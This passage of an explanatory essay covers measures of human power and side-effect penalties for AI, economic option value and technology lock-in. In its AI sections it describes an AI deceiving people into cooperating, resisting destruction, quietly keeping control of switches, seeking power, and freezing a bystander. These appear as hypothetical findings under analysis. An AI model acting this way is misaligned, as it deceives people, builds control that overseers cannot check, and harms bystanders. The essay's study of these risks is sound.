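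Adjusted reward = *R*(*a*) − λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*a*₀)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*a*₀)

where *R* is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose doing nothing leaves the AI able to score 5 on each of two auxiliary goals. An action that cuts one of them to 1 has a penalty of 0.4 times λ, and so does an action that raises one of them to 9. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so an AI that follows it has a reason not to accumulate abilities, but it also has a reason not to create useful new ones.

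The auxiliary goals can be random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, reports that goals generated without any knowledge of what people wanted still produced cautious and effective behaviour, and that variants of the method compared well with a reachability method on a range of gridworlds. Random goals probably work because breaking things lowers the score an agent can get on almost any goal.

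In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die there by fixed rules, and an agent can needlessly destroy them while doing its tasks. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still did its tasks and avoided many of the side effects. In the same year Krakovna and others proposed rewarding an AI for remaining able to do possible future tasks. The reward would count only tasks that would have been possible without the AI, so that it would have no reason to interfere with changes other people make.

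All these results come from small artificial worlds and an earlier period of AI research. Choosing λ remained guesswork for some years. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows other scores in place of *Q*. This makes the level of caution easier to set, but the scores still need to track something people care about. In the original method, they track what the AI could do, and a robot with a master key could lock every resident in their room while remaining able to go anywhere itself.

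### Counting what people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine parts of all these measures and apply them to people. They begin with a set of goals that a person might have, where a goal is simply a set of states in which the person would count it as attained. The person's capability for goal *g* in state *s* is

*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *g* already holds in *s*; 0 if everything has ended without it; otherwise γₕ · E[*C*(*s*′, *g*)]

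where *s*′ is the next state. This is the probability that the person would attain *g* if they tried, with the discount γₕ, slightly below 1, reducing it for each step of delay. The calculation uses a model of how people really act, including their mistakes and what they expect of others. The AI doesn't have to guess which goal the person has, only how they would behave if they had each one.

*Individual power* then combines the capabilities into one number:

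*I*ₕ = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that one certain outcome counts for more than two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which gives the following results if delay is ignored:

| What the person can attain | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals for certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |
| Either of two goals for certain | 2 × 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| Any of four goals, with a one-half chance of success | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 bits |
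| One outcome, whatever the person does | 1 × 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
| Heads or tails, whatever the person does | 2 × (½)² = ½ | −1 bit |

The useless switches now score nothing because they attain no goal, and so do shuffled controls that the person can't use. Unreliable choices lose much of their value. Someone with four options that each work half the time has no more power on this measure than someone with no choice. Not everyone would agree with this, because a patient choosing among four treatments, each with a one-half chance of producing its own distinct result, can still influence what happens. With ζ equal to 1, the same patient would have 1 bit of power.

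The formula follows from seven axioms, including that the labels of goals don't matter, that adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing, that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, and that the powers from two unrelated situations add up. The axioms imply that the exponent must exceed 1, but not that it should be 2.

The main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who can choose freely among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power, and with ζ = 2 a person facing *k* equally likely outcomes that they can't influence has −log₂ *k*. But the paper also requires every state to belong to some possible goal, so the person's present state always adds 1 to the sum and power can't fall below zero. Both the table and the symmetry argument leave out this requirement, so the case for exactly 2 is rather weak.

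To combine people, the measure gives most weight to those with least power:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·*I*ₕ)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure dislikes inequality. Take ξ = 1 and two people with 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so *P* is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, the sum is at least 1 from that person alone, and no amount of power for the other can make up for it.

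The last step combines moments in time and possible futures:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^*t* · 2^(−η·*P*ₜ))^ρ]

where *P*ₜ is the combined power *t* steps from now and γᵣ is the AI's own discount. A larger η favours keeping power steady over time, and a larger ρ favours avoiding uncertainty. The AI prefers actions with a higher *L* but only softly, taking the best-scoring one more often than the others rather than always. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might ruin exactly those.

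### Proofs, predictions and one small experiment

Several of the paper's claims about behaviour are theorems about toy situations. In one, the AI decides how many options to offer a person who makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. The best number by the paper's measure is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. This improves on maximising empowerment, which would mean offering as many options as possible, but the result is still odd. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the AI offers 19 options, and the person gets what they wanted only 53% of the time. With five options they would succeed 83% of the time, but their score on the measure would fall from 2.4 bits to 1.8. For fairly reliable people, setting ζ = 2 always leads the AI to offer so many options that they choose wrongly nearly half the time, whereas ζ = 3 would cut that to about a third.

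A second theorem concerns how many times the AI asks a person to confirm an order. If the person gives or confirms a wrong order 10% of the time and γₕ is 0.99, the capability for each goal is 0.891 when the AI obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks once and 0.958 when it asks twice, so it asks once. In an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the AI asked twice in the same problem because the formula left out the delay in the final, successful round. Other theorems show that the AI would announce binding commitments so that people could plan, and that it would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, which bears on corrigibility.

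The 2026 paper separates these results from predictions it makes without formal analysis. It predicts that the AI will follow social norms, split resources fairly evenly, and hold back the means of harming others, but also that it will do some things few people would welcome, such as planting false beliefs. The 2025 paper works through a case in which two people do best jointly if both cooperate, but each would rather defect if they expected the other to cooperate. If the AI makes each believe the other will defect, both cooperate, and each attains their goal with probability ¾. The measure favours this deception over correct beliefs, which would have led one person to succeed with probability 1 and the other with probability ⅓.

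The only experiment is in the 2025 paper. In a gridworld, a simulated person stood behind a locked door, and the AI's only reward was for increasing that person's power. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that helpful behaviour can come from the measure alone, without the AI knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment had only one simulated person, so it couldn't test how the measure distributes power among people. Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests to later work.

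Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest something that could be measured in real use. Suppose a service's users have ten possible goals, and records show which goals each session met and which one the user was after. If users get what they wanted 80% of the time (*p*) and a typical session happens to meet two of the ten goals, the rate expected by chance is 20% (*q*). The gap gives a minimum for how much the outcomes reveal about what users wanted:

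*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) = 1.2 bits

If the figure drops over the years, users may be losing their influence over what the service does. An operator would also have to check that the service succeeds more often than chance, since one that met two goals per session but never the right one would still score 0.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on this number, because doing so would corrupt the measurement.

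### The description decides the count

When outcomes are certain, an individual's power is the logarithm of the number of goals they can attain. This measure relies on counting, as Pattanaik and Xu's does, so it has the problem shown by the coloured ferries, that the result depends on how finely the options are divided. Suppose the residents of a town can reach both a hospital and a school. If each building counts as one goal, residents have 1 bit of power, and closing either building removes it. If the designers instead list the hospital's six wards as separate goals, residents have log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Closing the school then removes only 0.2 bits, while closing the hospital removes all 2.8. The town is the same in both cases, but an AI using this measure to decide which building to save would be indifferent in the first and choose the hospital in the second.

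Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list of goals. But someone still has to decide which states to tell apart. Relative reachability has the same weakness because it averages over states. Using random auxiliary goals only hides the weakness, since the designers still choose how to generate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note the risk that an AI with a say in the list could improve its score by rewriting it.

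The formula for *L* can score death above survival if the model describes death as the end of everything. Each further moment adds to the sum and so lowers the score, unless everyone's power is infinite. Take one person, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and γᵣ equal to 0.99. Three moments with 1 bit of power each give *L* = −0.57. If the person dies at once and the model ends there, the single moment with 0 bits gives a higher score, *L* = 0. To avoid this, a modeller has to describe death as a state that lasts as long as life would have. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper treats a permanent coma this way, but a system that learned its own model of the world might not.

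The choice of measure matters less if different measures generally agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three scores in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each: empowerment, the information that outcomes reveal about goals, and a score based on individual power. Empowerment and revealed information chose the same best state 58% of the time, and revealed information and individual power did so 42% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The best state by individual power also typically ranked in the top few per cent for revealed information. But the simulation had no useless switches or shuffled controls, which are the known causes of disagreement, so it only shows how well the measures agree without them.

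### Options as a source of power

An AI may become dangerous by keeping its own options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved that in many environments, the best strategy under most reward functions is to move towards states that leave more options available. For example, an agent might face a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If each of the four states is equally likely to score highest, going right is best three times out of four. If the final state on the left is being switched off, most goals give the agent a reason to avoid it.

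The theorem counts possible goals and assumes an agent that pursues its goal perfectly. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how likely a particular AI system is to behave this way. But it does show that "preserve future options" is a bad instruction unless it specifies whose options. Attainable utility preservation addresses this problem by penalising an AI for gaining abilities, and Heitzig and Potham address it by counting only human power.

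Counting only human power doesn't stop an AI from gaining more of its own. In an example in the 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that control parts of the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. If a box holds ten switches and people can read four, the robot hands over those four and keeps the other six, because handing them over would take time and help nobody. After ten such boxes, people control 40 switches and the robot controls 60. The robot leaves its 60 alone, but it would flip them if that were necessary to open the next box. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power keeps rising. However, their measure includes only what people can attain given the robot's expected behaviour. If the robot's model of itself is wrong, or someone else takes control of it, the 60 switches matter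 a great deal.

### One person's option, another's loss

An assistant that widens its user's choices may narrow those of other people nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 random gridworlds with a user, an AI assistant and a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help or harm. They measured how much the actions each person actually took influenced the situation three steps later. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, one trained to increase the user's influence reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could physically do, and one trained to infer the user's goal and help with it did so in 49% to 96%.

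The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-inferring assistant did this repeatedly, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

A measure of reachability could miss some losses of control. If a bystander can still get to every room, but only when the assistant happens to open the doors, no state has become unreachable, yet the bystander has lost the power to decide which room to enter.

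Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's influence to the assistant's objective with equal weight. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's success fell significantly. The layouts have 25 squares and neither person learns or objects, so the percentages don't carry over to offices or cities. But the results show that an assistant can harm a bystander without ill will, and that avoiding this harm can make the user less successful.

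Heitzig and Potham's parameter ξ protects the weakest person more strongly than equal weights do, but the protection weakens as more people stand to benefit. If someone loses their last binary choice, the total can still improve when more than 2^ξ − 1 others, each starting with 1 bit, gain enough. With ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 experiment, two others are enough. If each goes from two options to five, the total improves even though a third person has lost all choice. Ruling this out would require a ξ of about 20 for a city of a million and about 33 for the whole world. At such values the measure depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, and a tiny gain for that person outweighs enormous losses for everyone else.

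The score also depends on how many people there are. If *n* people have equal power *I*, then *P* = ξ*I* − log₂ *n*, so doubling the population lowers the score by 1 bit even if nobody loses any options. An AI with influence over births would have a reason to discourage them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, along with disputes about who counts as human.

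One person's options can also conflict with each other. In the 2025 paper, the AI considers giving someone a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. With the paper's example values, the AI hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million at each step. Most people would approve of that. But the same reasoning would lead the AI to withhold any irreversible choice that a person was at all likely to make and that it expected to leave them with much less power, even if they had thought it through.

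## When an open option is worth its cost

People can know how many futures remain open without knowing how much they should give up to keep them open. A town that leaves a valley wild for another year goes without the homes and rents that building there would have brought. In the 1970s economists, often with wild land in mind, worked out how to weigh such a loss against the value of choosing later.

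### A valley and a year's wait

Suppose the town would gain 2 this year (in millions of pounds, say) by developing the valley now. From next year on, the developed valley will be worth either +10 or −8, with equal odds, depending on how much its wetland protects the houses downstream from floods. Leaving it wild is worth 0, and nobody can undo the building. On average, developing now is worth

2 + ½ · 10 + ½ · (−8) = 3

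An analyst who compared this with 0 for never building would approve the plan. But the town could wait a year, study the wetland, and build only in the good case:

½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5

Waiting is better by 2, even though the town loses the first year's gain.

If the town waited but learned nothing, its best choice next year would be to build anyway, which is worth 1 on average. The difference between 5 and 1, which is 4, is the *quasi-option value*. Traeger (2013) defines this in *What's the Option?* as the value of learning to someone who has postponed the project.

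If the immediate gain is *g* instead of 2, developing now is worth *g* + 1 and waiting is still worth 5, so the town should build now when *g* is more than 4. By waiting, the town gives up *g* and avoids a one-half chance of losing 8. The value of the good case doesn't affect the break-even point, which would still be 4 if that case were worth 100, because the town would then build whether it had waited or not.

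Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, drew the general lesson, known as the *irreversibility effect*: planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the town in the example treats a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 as equally important. If *D* is what the developed valley will be worth next year and *W* what the wild one will be worth, the result follows from

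E[max(*D*, *W*)] ≥ max(E[*D*], E[*W*])

where E is again the average over chance. The left side is the value of choosing after learning (5) and the right side is the value of choosing before (1). The gap between them is the quasi-option value, so it can't be negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, remarked that using averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done it.

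Investment theorists define "option value" slightly differently. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck take the best the town can do if it may wait (5) and subtract the best it can do if it must build now or never (3), which gives 2. Traeger shows that this measure can differ from quasi-option value, though Fisher thought the two were equivalent. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that waiting is right. If the immediate gain were 6, the quasi-option value would still be 4, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would be 0 and the town should build now.

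The case for waiting is also weaker if the town can undo the building. If it could restore the valley for 3 in the bad case, developing now would be worth 2 + 5 − 1.5 = 5.5, which is more than waiting. The town does better to build now at any restoration cost below 4. Preservation can also be irreversible. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value points out that investment and policy costs may be as unrecoverable as a lost forest, for example when owners buy fishing boats that have no other use. A town that spends heavily on protecting its wetland can't get the money back if the wetland proves worthless, so the same argument can favour delaying protection.

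### When better information favours using things up

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that people who expect to learn more should keep more options open in some choices but not in others. He counts one source of information as better than another if everyone would do at least as well with it, whatever they have to decide.

For an all-or-nothing choice like the valley, a better study strengthens the case for waiting, because it raises the value of waiting while the value of building now stays at 3. Epstein gets the same result for a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner will learn, the less they should pave at first, unless every possible finding would lead them to pave still more.

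Saving is different. Spending is also irreversible, since money spent this year isn't available next year. Suppose someone divides 100 between three periods. Savings keep their value from the first period to the second, but from the second to the third they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal odds. The saver may or may not find out which in time for the second decision. With Epstein's formulas, the amount saved in the first period is as follows:

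| Relative risk aversion | Saved if no news is coming | Saved if full news is coming |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (mild) | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 (strong) | 71.1 | 70.3 |

*Relative risk aversion* measures how much a person dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. Better information makes each pound saved more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also makes the future less worrying, which is a reason to spend more now. The second effect is stronger when relative risk aversion is above 1. The farmland case has only the first kind of effect, because the amount of unpaved land limits what the planner can choose later but doesn't otherwise make the future richer or poorer.

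*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Wiping out a species is an all-or-nothing choice, so the prospect of learning more always counts against it. A fish stock that also feeds people is more like savings, and a community that expects better knowledge may reasonably catch a little more now.

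### Learning what to value

The town was unsure about a fact, but people can also be unsure whether they care about the right things. The same example covers this case if +10 and −8 are what building would be worth on two moral views that the town finds equally plausible, and the year of study becomes a year of argument. The sums stay the same, although putting two moral views on one scale is open to dispute. Bostrom's case for preserving option value and the case for a long reflection both work this way.

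The option is worth 5 only if next year's council learns which view is right, is free to act on it, and is decently motivated. If the council learns nothing, waiting is worth 1, so building now is better. The table gives the other break-even points, considering each possible failure separately.

| What has to go right | What happens otherwise | Chance needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|
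| The council can still build | The valley stays wild whatever it wants | Over 60% |
| The council follows the findings | It builds regardless | Over 50% |
| The council follows the findings | It does the opposite | Over 78% |
| The findings are correct | They point the wrong way | Over 78% |

A well-informed council that may want the opposite of what is good is therefore exactly as bad as a good council with unreliable findings. Small faults also add up. If there is a 90% chance that the council is free to build, a 90% chance that it follows the findings rather than doing the opposite, and a 90% chance that the findings are right, waiting is worth 3.04, barely more than the 3 from building at once.

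The calculation also assumes that a later change of mind would be an improvement. If the developer spends the year on advertising and the town comes to like the plan, the town's values have changed, but it may have learned nothing. Someone who treats every change of mind as learning will overvalue the option. People who are certain of their present values will think they have nothing left to learn and will want to lock those values in at once. Option value gives them no reason to wait unless they come to doubt themselves a little.

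### Why people give up options

In the valley, an extra option can't hurt, because a chooser who dislikes it can ignore it. This stops being true when other people act differently because they know the option exists.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) use the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose living there is worth 5 in total to those who would move in, a flood would cause 30 in damage, and levees would cost taxpayers 20. Once the houses are built, the government's best choice is to build the levees. People foresee this and move in, and the country ends up 15 worse off. If the government had no power to build levees, nobody would move in and the country would lose nothing.

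Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a drug, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but people who expect the government to allow copying have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott's main case is inflation. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people come to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. Economists call it *time inconsistency* when the best plan stops being the best choice once others have relied on it.

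Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it arises even in a society of identical households, where interests don't conflict. The remedy is a rule that later policymakers can't easily drop. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers fix them in advance. For example, a government could promise levees for houses built before a certain date and for no others.

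People also bind themselves because they distrust their own later motives. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study someone who divides a sum between spending now and saving for later. This person will soon learn how badly they need money now, which is a reason to stay free. But they will also feel a temptation to overspend, which is a reason for limits. At the moment of choice they maximise

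θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where *c* is spending, *k* is saving, *U* and *W* are the benefits of each, and θ is how pressing the present need is. Looking ahead, they would have wanted β to be 1. Temptation makes it smaller. Nobody else can observe θ, so a rule can't simply release money to people in real need.

For many patterns of need, the best rule is to require a minimum level of saving and allow complete freedom above it. A person with a β of 0.8 acts as if their need were 1.25 times what it is. Their need may well justify a moderate request to spend. But if they ask for more than even the greatest possible need would justify, temptation must be part of the reason, so refusing the excess does no harm.

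The table shows the best minimum for someone with 100 to divide, assuming needs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 times the average and both benefits are logarithmic.

| β | Minimum saving | Chance that the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no temptation) | None needed | 0% |
| 0.9 | 42 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100% |

As the later chooser's motives get worse, the best rule leaves less freedom, until at 0.5 it leaves none that the person would use. The requirement that future choosers be decently motivated is therefore a matter of degree. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's more general results. They showed that the best rule may sometimes have to waste money, for example through a penalty that benefits nobody, to stop people from overstating their needs.

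Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could justify spending caps for governments that want more spending than their citizens do. Halac and Yared analyze this case when economic shocks persist. They note that no fiscal constitution can spell out the right policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be best.

All this assumes that the earlier self is right. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, observes that when a person's choice in advance differs from their choice in the moment, it is unclear which is better. The problem is more serious when the two choosers are different generations. Founders who give the vote only to landowners could call any later wish to extend it a temptation, while their descendants could call the same wish moral progress. The founders would set β low and conclude that they should leave their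 descendants little freedom. They couldn't use the model to find out whether they were wrong, because they supply β themselves.

### The cost of delay

In the valley, the town lost 2 by waiting one year. If the study took *n* years, with the same loss each year, building now would be worth 2*n* + 1, and waiting would stop being worthwhile after two years. Delay can also be a disadvantage when people prefer benefits sooner. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the return is worth 1.5, but a period later, so an investor who values next period's benefits at less than two-thirds of today's should start now.

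The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether, and that waiting can be better only if people expect to have better information later or expect the action to become more beneficial. The case for keeping options open is therefore incomplete until someone says what they expect to learn, by when, and what will still be possible then.

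### Deals that depend on not knowing

Some agreements become impossible once the parties learn more. For example, nobody will insure a house against lightning after lightning has struck it. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse applies this to a possible *intelligence explosion*, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI that improves AI. Moorhouse argues that some good agreements will be impossible after such a period, whereas most people who worry about lock-in want to postpone lasting agreements until then.

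The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, after which the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With this *log utility*, the gamble is worth

½ · log₁₀ 10,000 + ½ · log₁₀ 1 = 2

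to each of them, the same as 100 units for certain. Yet they could agree on 5,000 each, fifty times as much.

The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 after each side has received the least it would accept. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 6,000 |
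| 95% | about 6,300 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 900 |

An even split suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. If a country that is behind holds out for better odds, the gain shrinks on average, whatever the starting odds. For example, if the leader's chance is 80%, the gain is about 8,400. Suppose news will raise that chance to 95% with probability two-thirds, or lower it to 50% with probability one-third. The expected gain after the news is only about 5,700. Moorhouse finds that the leader, not the weaker side, may prefer to wait, and that the weaker side can still benefit if it offers the leader a larger share for signing early.

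The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption of log utility. If the powers valued resources by their square root, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units to each, and the deal would roughly double that. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, and the deal would gain them nothing. A government that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible might value resources in nearly this way. Under log utility, the two sides could disagree considerably about the odds and still make a deal. Both would accept an even split if each thought its own chance of winning was 90%, but neither would at 95%.

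Moorhouse also thinks such a deal would be good for people who take no side. A single ruler could impose one set of values with no way to leave, while two systems would allow comparison, competition and trade between moral outlooks.

Individuals could make similar deals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own either 100 units or 10, with equal odds, depending on whether governments auction off resources in space. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it. If he pays her 30 units in the rich case and she pays him 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob also gains, because his original prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and his new ones are worth 35.5. Two people could also bet on moral questions, with an AI system they both trust as the judge. Someone who would do much more with resources if a particular moral theory proved correct could trade for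 a larger share in that case and a smaller share in others.

### Caps, expiry dates and enforcement

People may sign before they understand what they are giving up. Moorhouse recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and quickly sold theirs for very little, which left a small group of insiders extremely rich. A similar mistake after an intelligence explosion could be permanent if people could no longer earn money by working.

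For private deals, Moorhouse suggests three main safeguards. People might have to pass a test showing that they understand the terms. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may stake, for instance at 10%, so that even the worst decision would leave them with the rest. And an impartial body could void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable when they signed, but not just because that party lost the bet. The parties could also agree in advance that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds the terms were badly thought out.

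Deals between great powers could have expiry dates, like laws that lapse unless legislators renew them. A first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new negotiations near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would be. But an expiry date brings back part of the original problem, because whoever is stronger by then will dictate the new terms, and both sides may race for that position as the date approaches.

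Enforcement is the harder problem. Private deals can use courts, although common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. Great powers have no court above them, and a country that is sure it can take everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Moorhouse discusses several ways to hold such a deal together:

- **Growing in step.** Each side retaliates against small violations, as long as it can see what the other is doing and no single violation would be decisive. A secret build-up would defeat this.
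- **AI systems that enforce the deal against their own builders.** Each country would have to verify that the other's system really does so.
- **A jointly built force run by AI systems.** It would need enough strength to deter both countries, and its designers would have to make it impossible to capture.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, and points out that a deal can be worth signing even if it may fail. A more sceptical reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, replied that history is full of powerful parties that broke their agreements.

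Both may be right, depending on what happens when a deal breaks down. Suppose an even split has only a one-in-four chance of holding, and the two powers otherwise return to the original gamble. The deal is still worth about 266 units to each, compared with 100 without it. But if one of them trusts the deal and relaxes its efforts, so that its chance of winning after a breakdown falls from 50% to 10%, the deal is worth only about 17 units to that country, well below the 100 it would have without a deal. A weakly enforced agreement is therefore safe only for a country that maintains its efforts, which uses some of the resources the agreement was meant to save.

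Moorhouse's general argument is that everyone who signs expects to benefit and nobody else is hurt. That is plausible for Annie and Bob, but a split between two great powers would also determine what happens to everyone outside them. A joint force strong enough to hold both powers to the bargain could also stop anyone else from reopening it.

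## How technologies become hard to replace

Technologies often close off choices without anyone deciding that they should. This can happen when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next one, an effect economists call *increasing returns* to adoption. The economist W. Brian Arthur first worked out the standard model of this effect in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and later published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

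### A lead of three

In the model, people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Their payoffs are

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *a*ᴿ + *r* · *n*ᴬ | *b*ᴿ + *r* · *n*ᴮ |
| S-type | *a*ˢ + *s* · *n*ᴬ | *b*ˢ + *s* · *n*ᴮ |

where *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and *r* and *s* are how much each earlier adopter adds. An S-type gives up on B when

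*n*ᴬ − *n*ᴮ > (*b*ˢ − *a*ˢ)/*s*

and an R-type gives up on A when B's lead exceeds (*a*ᴿ − *b*ᴿ)/*r*. The order of arrival is random as far as any observer can tell, because it depends on small events such as when each person's old machine breaks down.

Say everyone's favourite starts at 10 and the other technology at 5, and each earlier adopter adds 2. The threshold is then 5/2, so a lead of three is enough. One possible run goes like this:

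| Arrival | Type | Choice | Users of A | Users of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | S | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | R | A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | R | A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | S | B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | R | A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | R | A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | S | A | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The eighth person prefers B, but A is now worth 5 + 10 = 15 to them and B only 10 + 4 = 14. Everyone who comes later will choose A, whatever their type. If the sixth and eighth people had swapped places, A's lead after eight arrivals would have been two and the market would still have been open.

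*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats technology A's lead in adopters as a random walk between two absorbing states, in each of which one technology is locked in. If lock-in occurs when either technology leads by three adopters, A's chance of winning from a lead of *x* is (*x* + 3)/6. That chance is 50% at the start and 67% after one R-type adopter has arrived and chosen A. Lock-in takes nine arrivals on average.

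The result depends on returns that keep rising. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. If both technologies become more expensive as more people adopt them, the model's market settles near an even split regardless of the order in which people arrive. Both technologies also survive in the earlier example if returns level off instead. If the benefit stopped growing after two adopters, it would never exceed 4, too little to outweigh a preference worth 5.

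### The price of changing course

Neither technology in that run was better, but sensible choices can also lead to a poor result. Suppose everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adopter, while B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone else. The 101st person gets 110 from A, but would have got 308 from B if the first hundred had chosen it. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the market chooses the best technology only under certain conditions.

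A government could pay newcomers to choose B until it was attractive enough without the subsidy. This would cost about 2 if the government acted before anyone had chosen, 30 after ten people had chosen A, and 1,785 after a hundred had. At that point a small subsidy would achieve nothing, because it would win over too few people for B to catch up. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to intervene at the outset, but that is when governments know least about a technology's eventual merits. Waiting a year kept both options open for the town with the wild valley, whereas here it lets one of them close, so a government that wants to learn more first may have to pay to keep the weaker technology in use.

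### What keeps users where they are

Arthur's single number for the benefit of earlier adopters combines several things, and some of them are much easier to undo than others.

*Sunk cost* is the easiest kind of lock-in to undo. A firm owns a machine that costs 6 a year to run, and a better one would cost 4 a year to run plus 3 a year to buy. The firm keeps the old machine because 6 is less than 7. When that machine wears out, the firm will switch, because it would not buy the same machine again at a total of 9 a year. Anyone who wants the change sooner can pay the firm the difference of 1 a year.

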